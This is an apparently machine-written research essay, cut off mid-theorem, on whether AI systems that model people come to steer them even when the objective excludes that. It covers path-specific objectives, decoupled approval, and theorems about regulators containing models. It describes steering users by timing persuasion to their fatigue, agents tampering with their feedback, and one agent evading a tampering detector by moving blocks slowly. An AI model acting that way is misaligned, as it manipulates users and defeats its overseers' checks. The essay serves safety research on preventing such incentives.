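# Whether Capable Optimizers Rediscover Human Models Excluded from Their Objective

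## Using a model of people to interpret them, not to steer them

In AI safety research, a human model is a learned representation that predicts how people judge, choose, err or react. Recommender systems, robots that learn from demonstrations and chat assistants all rely on human models to some degree, because people seldom state everything they want and the system has to infer the rest from their behavior. A system that can predict how a person will react to each of its possible actions can also choose the action that leads to the highest-scoring reaction.

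Some proposed AI designs try to let a system use its model of people to interpret them but not to steer them. The designers arrange training so that nothing rewards the system for changing the person it is interpreting. It is unclear whether this still prevents steering once the system becomes very good at finding ways to score well.

In a post on the subject, Kumar and Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers, distinguish people's actual preferences (what they would want on reflection) from procedures that stand in for them, such as approval, or what looks good in the time available. Human models are among these procedures. Their example is an accurate predictor of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. It captures what people approve, which can differ from what they would want on reflection.

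### Why a learner of preferences needs a model of mistakes

Suppose an online shopping assistant works for one user over several months. Late one evening, after comparing kettles for forty minutes, the user buys the first one with free delivery. An assistant that treats this purchase as a considered preference will keep recommending similar kettles. A better assistant estimates how tired the user was, perhaps from the hour, the length of the session and the typing errors, and gives the purchase less weight.

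The usual way to formalize this is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people are more likely to choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of choosing option *a* is proportional to e^(β·u(*a*)), where u(*a*) is the option's worth to the person and β measures how reliably the person picks what they value. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows the person becomes nearly certain to pick the best option. Suppose a user values one of two kettles, A or B, one unit more than the other, and the assistant initially considers each equally likely to be the favourite. If the user then buys A, the probability that A is the favourite rises to 88% for a rested user with β = 2, but only to 62% for a tired user with β = 0.5. (These values of β are invented for illustration.) *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) studies a learner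 that first fits β to the person's feedback and then infers what the person values.

The effect of tiredness on choices is less settled than the example suggests. In *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015) tired students with 60 to 90 minutes of a memory task, then compared their choices between gambles and sure amounts with those of a group that had watched relaxing videos. Fatigue made the students' choices less consistent from one test to the next, roughly as a lower β would, but did not shift their taste for risk in either direction. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, however, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) looked for fatigue in the urgency ratings that Swedish nurses gave to callers on a medical advice line, and every main test strongly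 favoured no effect. The tired shopper is best taken to represent any state that makes a choice a poor guide to preference, such as hurry or distraction.

Random errors are also easier to handle than the consistent errors people make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that predicts this person's behaviour well might still be wrong about what they value. The paper addresses this by building the bias into the model. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward at delay *d* counts for only 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, so a nearby temptation can outweigh a better option further off. Given three episodes in which a simulated person ended up twice at a donut shop and once at a vegetarian cafe, the model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring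 the cafe. This favours the cafe only slightly, but a model without the bias favoured the donut shop and had to treat the cafe visit as noise.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated people whose biases they could set to measure how much assuming the wrong bias harms inferences about what a person wants. Treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping one's initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength, gave much better results in many cases.

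They also found, to their surprise, that biased behaviour can reveal more than flawless behaviour, provided the learner models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four reward settings they tried, so the learner found out almost nothing by watching. A driver who planned only three steps ahead drove differently depending on the setting, and watching that driver removed about half of the learner's uncertainty about the reward. No real people took part, and learning an accurate model of a real person's biases is much harder than writing one into a simulation. Still, the result gives designers a reason to model people's errors in detail.

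### The same estimate as a sales tool

Suppose the shopping assistant can attach a countdown timer to a product, and that the timer adds a fixed pull towards buying (one unit in the exponent) whether or not the user is tired. The product is worth one unit less to the user than keeping the money. The timer raises the chance of a purchase from 12% to 27% if the user is rested (β = 2), and from 38% to 62% if the user is tired (β = 0.5). The assistant can therefore use the same estimate of β to discount the kettle as evidence and to choose when to start the timer.

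The direction of this result depends on how we assume the timer works. If it made the product seem more valuable, the rested user would respond more strongly. We need to know β in either case.

The evidence for real shoppers is thinner. *The Effect of Decision Fatigue on Food Choices*, a narrative review, describes fatigued people as more susceptible to advertisements and convenience-driven prompts, though the Swedish result casts doubt on whether this holds everywhere. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) lists the listener's mental state and the timing of a message among the conditions that affect persuasion, and notes that how much an AI can exploit timing still needed study.

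A model of choice is in effect a function that gives the probability of each choice from the person's values, their state (such as tiredness) and their situation. The same function can be used to interpret a person, by holding the choice and situation fixed and finding the values that best explain the choice, or to steer them, by holding the values fixed and searching for a situation that makes the desired choice likely. Interpretation needs the function to be accurate in situations that actually occurred, while steering uses it in situations chosen for their effect, where it may be wrong.

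*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested whether a model trained to predict people's choices can also be used to steer them. *Models that learn how humans learn* had earlier used a neural network that predicts people's choices to characterize differences between psychiatric groups. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a network of this type on the choices of 484 people in a simple game, in which players pick one of two squares and sometimes earn a reward. They trained it only to predict the next pick, then froze it. Next they trained a second system to decide which picks would be rewarded, and this system earned a reward whenever the frozen network picked a target square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not simply reward the target and never the alternative.

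When 157 new people played against the finished system, they picked the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. The frozen network had picked it 76.4% of the time, so the steering worked slightly less well on real people. The system assigned the other square's rewards to trials when the player was unlikely to pick it, so players missed most of them.

A model that Dezfouli and colleagues had fitted purely for prediction was therefore good enough for steering. But they explicitly rewarded the second system for steering, so the experiment leaves open whether a system would steer people without that reward. George, Iyer and colleagues have since proposed, in *Attractor Inversion*, what they describe as the first deployable way to audit reward schedules for this kind of covert steering.

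*Inference use* of a human model means using it to work out what a person wants or believes from what they do, as when the assistant discounts the late-night kettle. *Optimization use* means using it to choose actions because of how they will change what the person does, thinks or approves, as when the assistant saves the timer for the evening. The distinction concerns how the system selects its actions, not whether they cause harm, and the worry is about optimization use that nobody chose and nobody is checking. An assistant that waits until morning to ask an important question, because a rested user answers differently, is making an optimization use that most users would welcome, and Dezfouli and colleagues trained one of their own steering systems to bring about fair outcomes in an exchange game.

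### What training rewards

Training a system means adjusting it to raise or lower a number, called the *objective*. For the shopping assistant, the objective might be revenue, or the match between its recommendations and the user's inferred preferences. The *policy* is the part of the system that maps what it observes (the search terms, the hour, the tiredness estimate) to what it does, such as listing three kettles or starting a countdown. A *world model* predicts what happens next, given the present state and an action. For example, it might predict that a user shown a certain product with a timer at eleven at night will buy it with probability 0.62. Since most of what happens in a shop is something the customer does, the assistant's world model will probably contain a human model, even if its designers don't call it one.

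A neural network computes all this with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. The *gradient* is the direction in which each weight should move to improve the objective slightly, and training consists largely of repeatedly computing the gradient and nudging the weights. If late-night timers raise the score, training will tend to make them more likely.

An objective gives the assistant an *incentive* to influence the user when some policy open to it would score higher by influencing them. This incentive is a property of the scoring, so it can exist even if training never happens to find such a policy and the assistant never acts on it.

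Objectives that look harmless can also create incentives of this sort. Revenue is an obvious case, since a worn-down customer's money counts as much as anyone's. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a subtler one, in which a media platform wants only to make its users happy and judges this by how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side, which automatically continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. Otherwise, the user's reflective side decides whether to leave. Sessions get longer when the reflective side has more to gain from staying or when the content grips the impulsive side more often, and the platform cannot tell which has happened from session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because the guests keep emptying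 it.

### The question, and why designers care about the answer

The objective therefore has to meet a strict condition, which is that the assistant's score never rises because the user has changed. The assistant earns credit for reading the user correctly and offering what the user already wanted, but it earns nothing extra for an offer that works by wearing the user down. Path-specific objectives, which count only the effects of an action that do not pass through the user, are one attempt to define such a score. Under such an objective, would a sufficiently capable learner still come to use the human model, or an equivalent it builds itself, to influence the user?

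"Capable" here means good at finding policies that score well, including ones the designers did not think of. The simple argument against rediscovery is that training strengthens whatever raises the score, and by assumption influencing people does not raise it. The simple argument for rediscovery is that designers will meet this assumption only approximately, and a more capable learner is better at finding whatever they missed.

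A design that relies on the separation is at serious risk if capable optimizers do rediscover excluded human models. Interpretation improves with every bias the human model captures, so the model will be a good one, and if the separation failed, the policy would gain a detailed account of the user's weak points. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." They are concerned about ordinary bugs as much as clever learners, since a small mistake in implementing a safe design could produce a similar design that is unsafe. This is part of their case for putting more work into systems that don't use human models.

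They also worry that human models make audits less reliable. If a system with no human model proposes a transit network for a city and the people checking the proposal like it, their approval is decent evidence that the proposal is good. If the system has a model of what people approve, their approval is weaker evidence, because the proposal may be better at winning them over than at serving the city. The shopping assistant's designers would face this problem as soon as they asked users how satisfied they were.

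Designers also cannot count on users to notice when a system steers them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book through either a search page or a chat assistant, after secretly designating a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. On the search page, which listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. Putting those books first in the assistant's recommendations made no significant difference (26.8%), but when the researchers instructed the assistant to persuade, the figure rose to 61.2%. Only 22.3% of the people in that group reported noticing any bias. With an upfront warning and a "Sponsored" label, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, which was not a statistically significant drop. Because the researchers told the assistant to persuade, the experiment does not test whether a separation between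 interpreting people and steering them would hold, but it gives some idea of how much steering the separation would prevent.

Some assistants already receive this kind of information. In *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), a prompt gives the assistant a record of the user's current memories, thoughts and feelings and tells it to use them to give the best possible response. A checklist in the prompt asks what would serve the user's long-term goal, and what would be helpful rather than merely catering to preferences. This advice is sensible but not binding, and the assistant uses the record directly to choose its reply. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) adds that an assistant with a long memory can refine its model of where and how a user can be influenced with each conversation.

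The separation could fail in several ways. A system that never receives the tiredness estimate may reconstruct it from its other data. When one network both infers preferences and chooses actions, training on each task changes weights that the other uses, so a representation learned for interpreting the user may end up informing the policy. A trained network may learn to search over future actions, though nobody designed it to, and that search may use the network's predictions about people. A system trained only on immediate rewards should have no incentive to manipulate a user today for a sale next week, but it may still learn to optimize over longer periods.

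## Ways to keep a human model out of the objective

A designer who wants the shopping assistant to use its estimate of the user's tiredness only for interpretation can intervene in five places, though each leaves gaps: the training data, the policy's inputs, the gradients, the causal paths that count towards reward, and the period over which the assistant adds up reward.

Filtering the training data is the bluntest option. The designer deletes timestamps, session lengths and typing errors from the logs, hoping that the assistant never learns to recognize when a shopper is tired. The assistant may still infer tiredness from the remaining purchases. If it doesn't, it can no longer give less weight to a kettle that a tired shopper bought late at night.

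Withholding the estimate from the policy is less drastic, because another part of the system can still use it to infer what the user values. However, the policy may respond to a proxy instead. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a university that predicts applicants' grades and does not want the predictions to depend on race. Race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the grades, so the best predictor will respond to race through the school even if it never sees race. The designer therefore has to withhold the school as well. Similarly, a policy that has no tiredness estimate can still respond to tiredness if it can read a clock.

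A stop-gradient can keep the sales reward from changing the human model, but the policy can still use whatever the human model already computes.

Shortening the time horizon means scoring the assistant only on its current reply. The assistant can still gain from steering that works immediately, such as the countdown timer. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tested short horizons in a simulated 3D game where an agent collects apples and can also corrupt its own feedback by moving the blocks that record it. An agent that maximized long-run reward tampered in 78% of episodes. Agents that maximized only the approval of their current action tampered in 18% or 26%, depending on the learning algorithm. These agents did not seek out the blocks, but they used them when the route to the apples passed close by. Uesato and colleagues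 also note that one "action" in a real system might be an instruction that starts a long series of smaller steps, which leaves room for a lot of steering within one action.

The remaining option is to change which causal paths count towards reward. The assistant may know how tired the user is and may plan over months, but its score leaves out any gain that comes from making the user more tired. Defining such a score requires a precise way to identify those gains.

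### Reading incentives off a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision problem. Each variable is a node, and arrows run from cause to effect without forming loops. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for what it maximizes, and the rest for ordinary variables. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent observes that variable before it chooses.

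The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a recommender that chooses posts to maximize clicks, using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the clicks depend on both the posts and the influenced opinions.

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if controlling X is a way for it to gain utility. The definition requires that, under every optimal policy, expected utility would change if X alone took the value X_d that some other decision *d* would have given it. In symbols, E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U], where both expectations are conditional on what the agent observed.

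Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision, through X, to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to X, the agent's decision cannot affect X, and if no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X does not affect the agent's utility. They also show that any diagram with a path through X from the decision to utility can be given numbers that produce the incentive. A path therefore shows only that the incentive is possible, but the absence of a path rules it out whatever the numbers are.

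*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who cares about test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Student illness also affects the results, but the lecturer has no incentive to control it because the decision doesn't affect it. In the recommender's diagram, the user's influenced opinions lie between the posts and the clicks, so the recommender has an incentive to control those opinions. For instance, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably.

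The diagram says nothing about how strong an incentive is, and it is only as good as the designer's knowledge of what causes what.

### Delicate state

Some bad incentives are hard to fix with a better reward because nobody knows what that reward would be. For example, it would be hard to list the political opinions that a recommender should encourage. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the environment *delicate* if it is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate influence on it can easily do harm).

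The paper lists several sources of subtlety. There may be no defensible ranking of the possible values, as with political opinions, or there may be one that we don't trust the designers to write down. The designers may be unable to enforce the reward because the agent can alter the mechanism that computes it. The law may forbid rewarding an agent for changing a variable, such as a share price. Or the designers may want to keep roles separate, as when we ask judges to apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

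Removing the incentive to control a delicate state makes a system safe only if the state is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but withstands careless handling. They suggest that political beliefs might be like this, since most people already withstand pressure from many directions. Tiredness is less likely to be stable, because an assistant that honestly helps someone compare forty kettles will tire them without aiming to.

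Farquhar and colleagues do not offer a way to prove stability. They regard it as an empirical question and a matter of degree.

### The path-specific objective

Let *a* be an action the agent is considering, *ā* a default action, and Z the delicate state. Write the agent's total reward as U(*a*, Z), since it depends on the action both directly and through what happens to Z. Let Z_a be the delicate state that follows from *a*, and Z_ā the one that would have followed from the default. Switching from the default to *a* changes the total reward by

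U(*a*, Z_a) − U(*ā*, Z_ā).

This includes whatever the agent gains by changing Z. To leave that out, let the action change but hold the delicate state where the default would have put it:

U(*a*, Z_ā) − U(*ā*, Z_ā).

The second term is the same for every *a*, so dropping it doesn't change which action is best, and the agent can maximize U(*a*, Z_ā). This *path-specific objective* is the return computed with the delicate state set to what it would have been under the default action. Because Z_ā does not depend on *a*, no path leads from the action through the delicate state to the reward, so by the theorem above the agent has no instrumental control incentive on that state.

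When the agent acts over several steps, an action can also change the delicate state indirectly, by changing another part of the environment that later affects it. Farquhar and colleagues call the rest of the environment the robust state. They cut the arrows into the delicate state from both the agent's actions and the robust state. They also assume a fixed policy for the agent's later actions when scoring the present one.

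With the invented numbers from the timer example, the shopping assistant can show the timer after a short session, when the user is rested and buys with probability 27%, or prolong the session until the user is tired and buys with probability 62%. An ordinary objective favours the long session. If tiredness is the delicate state and a short session is the default, the path-specific objective scores the long session as though the user were still rested, at 27%, so the assistant gains nothing by tiring the user.

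The optimizer still gains from the timer, because the timer also sways rested users without making them more or less tired. The objective protects only the variables that the designers have declared delicate.

Scoring this way requires an estimate of Z_ā, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get one. With a *policy baseline*, the designers choose a policy they trust and simulate what the delicate state would do under it. This is the most principled choice, but it needs a good simulator. With a *state baseline*, they write down a rule for how the delicate state usually changes by itself, for example that shoppers get slightly more tired each hour. With a *fixed state*, they assume it stays as it is now, which is reasonable if they can measure it and expect little change. In every case, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive comes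 back.

### Why experiments cannot supply the answer

Companies usually learn an action's effects by trying it on some users and not others. This method generally fails for path-specific effects when more than one step is involved.

Suppose that the assistant can show either a long buying guide or a plain list, and that the list is the default. Some users become absorbed in what they read. Absorbed users always end up tired, and other users never do. A user buys only if they are absorbed and not tired. The path-specific score of the guide is the share of users whom the guide would absorb and who would not have been tired after the list. Suppose the guide and the list each absorb half of all users. The score is then 0 if they absorb the same users, and 0.5 if the guide absorbs exactly the users whom the list does not.

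An experiment cannot distinguish these cases, since each user sees only the guide or the list, and in both groups half become absorbed and nobody buys anything. Showing both to the same person doesn't help, because the first affects how they respond to the second.

The difficulty is that absorption affects the sale by two routes, interest in the product, which counts, and tiredness, which doesn't. Calculating the score requires absorption's value under the guide for one route and its value under the list for the other, for the same person at the same moment. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl on variables of this kind, and note that the robust state after the agent's first step is such a variable.

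In a simulator, the designers can rerun the same simulated user with the same random draws and see both outcomes. With real people they have to make an assumption, such as that being absorbed by the guide is independent of being absorbed by the list, which gives a score of 0.25. A wrong assumption makes the score inaccurate, but it does not restore the incentive as long as the assumed delicate state is the same for every action.

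### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that is trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A long path gets there late. A short path is quick, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. The agent can *barge*, which pushes the person into the water. These are the payoffs:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
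| Take the long path | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short path | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | person goes into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, then takes the short path and collects 10. If the person's position is the delicate state, an agent using the fixed-state estimate scores every plan as though the person stayed on the path. It scores that plan 0, because the short path remains blocked, and the long path 1, so it takes the long path.

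If the person falls in for some other reason, however, the agent takes the short path, because it scores its next move with the person already in the river and the short path is worth 10. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random a tenth of the time, so that it occasionally pushed the person in by accident. Its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43. They also computed a corrected return that subtracts 11 for each push, which is what a designer would want if the rule were easy to write. On that measure the ordinary agent scored −1, the path-specific agent 1, and the path-specific agent that sometimes acted at random 0.9. An agent that refused the short path even after an accident would have scored below 0.9.

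They say that in many cases this flexibility is what we want, but it is less comforting with a human model. For example, a user of the shopping assistant may arrive already exhausted. The assistant did not cause the tiredness, so the objective takes it as given, and the assistant gains more from the timer than it would with a rested user. An assistant trained this way would not wear anyone down, but it would have an incentive to find out which users were already worn down and act on it. The guarantee does not cover this optimization use of the human model.

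### Frozen preference models

Several earlier proposals are path-specific objectives with a particular choice of default. In the *frozen preference model* of Everitt and colleagues, the designers train a separate model of what the user likes, stop updating it, and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of the clicks the recommender gets. This is the fixed-state estimate applied to the user's opinions. The recommender still has an incentive to show posts the user likes, but it gets no extra reward for changing what the user likes.

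A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (2021) gives an example in which a recommender lines up five posts, each ending with a link to the next. Users click a link to a cat post with probability 50%. They click a first panda post with probability 40%, but anyone who reads it becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks every later panda link. Five panda posts bring an average of 2 clicks, against about 0.97 for five cat posts. If the recommender predicts clicks with users' opinions held fixed, the panda posts' predicted total is about 0.66, so it shows cats.

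The result depends on how the designers obtained the 40%. Suppose they fitted the click model to old logs of users who saw runs of panda posts. Of 100 such users, 60 see one link and leave without clicking, while 40 see five links and click them all. That makes 200 clicks on 260 links, or 77%. A model that learns this average will rate pandas above cats. A recommender that maximizes the model's predictions will then show pandas and turn users into enthusiasts, even though the model is frozen and the diagram contains no path through influenced opinions.

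*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which Farquhar and Everitt co-wrote, makes this criticism in general form. It uses a second kind of diagram, which adds a node for the mechanism behind each variable, such as the way a user's opinions respond to posts. If the designers fitted the click model to past behaviour, a change in how people respond would change the click model, and through it the policy. The recommender is then adapting to the way its posts influence people, which the frozen model was meant to prevent. The original diagram looks the same whether or not this is happening. The paper concludes that the graphical analysis is reliable only when nothing else in the system shapes the mechanisms behind the variables that the agent does not choose, and it lists path-specific objectives among the applications that this criticism affects.

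In this case the data brings a model of how people change back into the objective, even if the policy is not clever. Everitt and colleagues warned that the click model has to predict what the *original* user would click, and they suggested training it on posts offered one at a time. The commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post agrees that this would work, but notes that using only one post per user throws away most of the data and might make the recommendations much worse.

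### Decoupled approval

The other special case, *decoupled approval*, concerns a system that learns from people's ratings and can also affect how they rate. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user for a satisfaction rating and learns to turn them into someone who gives high ones.

Their solution is to separate what the agent does from what the person rates. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, *a*, and asks the person to rate the other, *k*. Training then makes *k* more or less likely according to the rating. If δ(*k*) is the person's honest approval of *k*, and *c* is the amount by which the action *a* has inflated the rating, the update is

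(δ(*k*) + *c*) · ∇log π(*k*),

where π(*k*) is the probability that the policy gives to *k*, and ∇log π(*k*) is the direction in the weights that makes *k* more likely. Because *a* and *k* are independent, the average contribution of the inflation is the average of *c* times the average of ∇log π(*k*). The latter is always zero, since the probabilities sum to one and the policy cannot make every action more likely at once. So the inflation cancels, and on average the update is the one that honest ratings would have produced. In ordinary training *k* and *a* are the same action, so whichever actions inflate the rating most become more likely.

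Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a policy baseline. The delicate state is the mechanism that produces the ratings, and the default is another sample from the agent's own policy.

In the apple game, decoupling reduced one algorithm's tampering from 18% of episodes to 6%. An agent with protected feedback also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the remaining tampering is probably accidental. The decoupled agent's average return was 13.7, compared with 14.8 for the agent with protected feedback and 1.0 for the ordinary agent. With a second algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. These are averages over two training runs, and the approval came from a pre-trained network, not a person.

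Uesato and colleagues also tried punishing the ordinary agent for tampering, using a detector trained to recognize it. The agent tampered in 84% of episodes and got past the detector in 46% of them by learning to move each block a little at a time. An agent with an incentive to tamper will look for tampering that the detector misses, but the decoupled agent had no such incentive.

The cancellation depends on a strong assumption that tampering raises the ratings of all actions by the same amount, as a button that adds ten points to every score would. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it raises its own ratings in particular, and their proof does not cover such actions. This matters a great deal when the rater is a person, because an eloquent reply can leave the reader thinking better of eloquent replies. They suspected that the method would still help if the policy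 rarely chose such actions to begin with, but did not show it.

### Influence without an incentive

A path-specific objective makes the agent indifferent to what happens to the delicate state, but doesn't make it careful. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent with no incentive to control the delicate state can still affect it systematically while pursuing something else. In their simulated recommender, users' preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were completely random.

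Armstrong and Gorman think the problem is worse than ordinary side effects. In their example, a mobile game picks opponents for new players in order to sell them equipment. Two swords are equally good, but one is flashier and more expensive. A player who loses to someone with the flashy sword will overrate it and buy it. If the designers instead score the game on what a player with the original ranking of the swords would buy, the score counts a sale of the cheaper sword whichever opponent the game picks, so the game gains nothing by choosing the one with the flashy sword.

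But the objective still counts the other things the player learns from the match. Suppose that losing to the flashy sword teaches the player moves that only that sword allows. The game then has a legitimate reason to arrange that match every time, and the player still comes away overrating the sword. When the delicate variable changes together with something the objective counts, an agent can end up behaving as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

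In the comments on the post, one of the developers of the incentive concept agreed that an agent can still influence a variable when this incentive is absent. They had added "instrumental" to the name to distinguish control as a means from control as a side effect. A later version of the paper by Carey and colleagues adds a broader concept, the impact incentive, which covers the variables an agent will affect whether or not it uses them as a means.

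The theorem also describes only policies that are optimal for the modified objective. A more capable optimizer comes closer to the optimum, where the incentive to steer is absent, so greater capability should bring the steering back only if the designers' diagram is wrong.

If a system learned to steer people during an earlier stage of training, a path-specific objective neither rewards nor penalizes it for continuing. The habit would fade only if it also lowered the system's performance on something the objective measures.

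Cutting a path can also remove influence that is honest. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested path-specific objectives in two small games by cutting the path from one player's signal to the other player's decision. In a war game, a defender who is usually strong can stand firm or retreat, and the attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. Without the cut, a weak defender learns to stand firm, which deceives the attacker. With the cut, it can no longer score by influencing the attacker, and it learns to retreat. In the other game, one player knows a number and the other has to guess it, so the informed player can score only by influencing the guess. With the path cut, the informed player learns nothing, because the cut removes honest reports along with false ones.

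The designers of the shopping assistant can't classify the user's wish to buy as delicate. That would remove the assistant's incentive to use the timer, but also its incentive to give accurate advice about kettles, which works through the same wish.

Sahbane and colleagues got honest and useful behaviour in both games from *shielding*, which rejects any candidate policy that fails a check for deception. Their check ran through every possible situation in the game and needed a safe policy to start from. They expected the exhaustive check might become intractable in larger problems.

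*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes removing incentives to influence people as deliberately giving a system an incorrect causal model. A path-specific objective does this when it scores actions as if they had no effect on the user's state. But the designers then have to know what that state is and how it would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues list the difficulty of observing psychological states, such as beliefs, among the obstacles to using the method. For the shopping assistant, the designers would need a good estimate of how tired each user is and a prediction of how tired they would have become anyway, so the training process itself needs a detailed human model.

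## Whether competence requires a model of people

Suppose the designers of the shopping assistant never give its policy an estimate of tiredness, and score it with a path-specific objective so that it earns nothing by tiring people. If selling kettles well requires some grasp of how tired people behave, training will produce the estimate anyway. Several researchers have proved theorems of roughly this form, in which competence implies a model. How much these theorems undermine the separation depends on what "having" a model means, and it can mean at least four things.

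### Four grades of rediscovery

A human model is *implicit* in a policy if an outsider who can send requests to the system, but cannot look inside it, could reconstruct the model from the system's choices. If the assistant starts the countdown timer at eleven at night and never at noon, its behaviour carries some information about when people give in. This weak sense is in use. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) remarks that the meaning of "world model" is still ambiguous and that a plain policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one.

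The model is *readable* if someone can recover it from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its output. The usual tool is a probe, a small predictor that researchers train to estimate something (here, how tired the user is) from those numbers.

A system's model of a user's tiredness is *active* if it affects which action the system chooses. To test this, researchers alter only the tiredness signal inside the network and see whether the recommendations change as they would for a user who really was more tired. The system might still use an active model only for inference, such as giving less weight to a user's late-night interest in kettles.

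Finally, the model is *exploited* if the system makes optimization use of it and earns reward that way.

A system can reach some of these grades without the others. The network computes its policy from its activations, so whatever is implicit in its behaviour must also be in the activations, though perhaps in a form that no probe would find. But an agent may learn a good model and plan badly with it, as *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out. Its behaviour would then reveal little of what a probe could find.

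A thermostat is a simple comparison for the assistant. It keeps an office between 19°C and 25°C with a metal strip that bends as the air cools and closes a switch. The bend is a readable record of the temperature, and it also controls the heating. But it records only the present temperature. Nothing in the device predicts how fast the room will cool when someone opens a window, and nobody could work that out from the rule "switch on at 19°C". The thermostat keeps the people in the office comfortable without any grade of model of them, because whoever chose the range had already modelled what they would find comfortable.

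The thermostat is therefore a counterexample to the crudest version of the necessity argument, that any system serving people well must model them. The shopping assistant has a harder job, because no one can give it a fixed range that works for every customer.

### An old theorem about regulators

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, so by this claim a good thermostat would be a model of its room.

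Conant and Ashby's theorem is weaker than their paper's title suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) explain in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby showed only that *some* good regulators are models, namely those that are not unnecessarily complex. Conant and Ashby also use "model" in a weak sense. According to Richens and colleagues, the proof establishes that an agent which makes its environment as predictable as possible must, under several strong assumptions, act deterministically. Conant and Ashby then interpret this deterministic rule as a model. The rule could be a constant, so a heater wired permanently on would count as a model if the room happened to settle at 21°C.

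Control theory has a related but more rigorous result, the internal model principle. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states it, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must, under suitable conditions, contain a working copy of whatever generates them. For example, a device that perfectly cancels a steady hum has to produce the same hum internally. But the principle assumes perfect performance, which no one achieves when dealing with people.

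Virgo and colleagues preserve the universal claim by changing what counts as a model. They prove, without further assumptions, that whenever an agent succeeds at regulation, an observer can consistently describe its internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates as it receives sensory input. However, the observer attributes these beliefs, and they may be trivial, such as a single belief that never changes. Even a thermostat has a model in this sense, so we cannot use the theorem to predict whether a shopping assistant will learn how tired people react to timers.

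### Reading probabilities off a policy

Richens and colleagues wanted a result without this weakness, one in which the model must predict what the environment will actually do. They were also responding to an older view, which they trace to Rodney Brooks, that intelligent behaviour can emerge from acting and perceiving without any learned representation of the world.

Their environment has a finite set of states. In each state the agent picks one of at least two actions, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. P_ss′(*a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. A table of all these probabilities is a complete world model. They also assume that the agent always sees which state it is in, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

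A goal specifies a state the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. It can include several sub-goals in a fixed order, as well as alternatives. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. An agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best that any agent could achieve. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 72% of the time.

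Theorem 1 concerns any agent that meets this standard for some *n* greater than 1. Its policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

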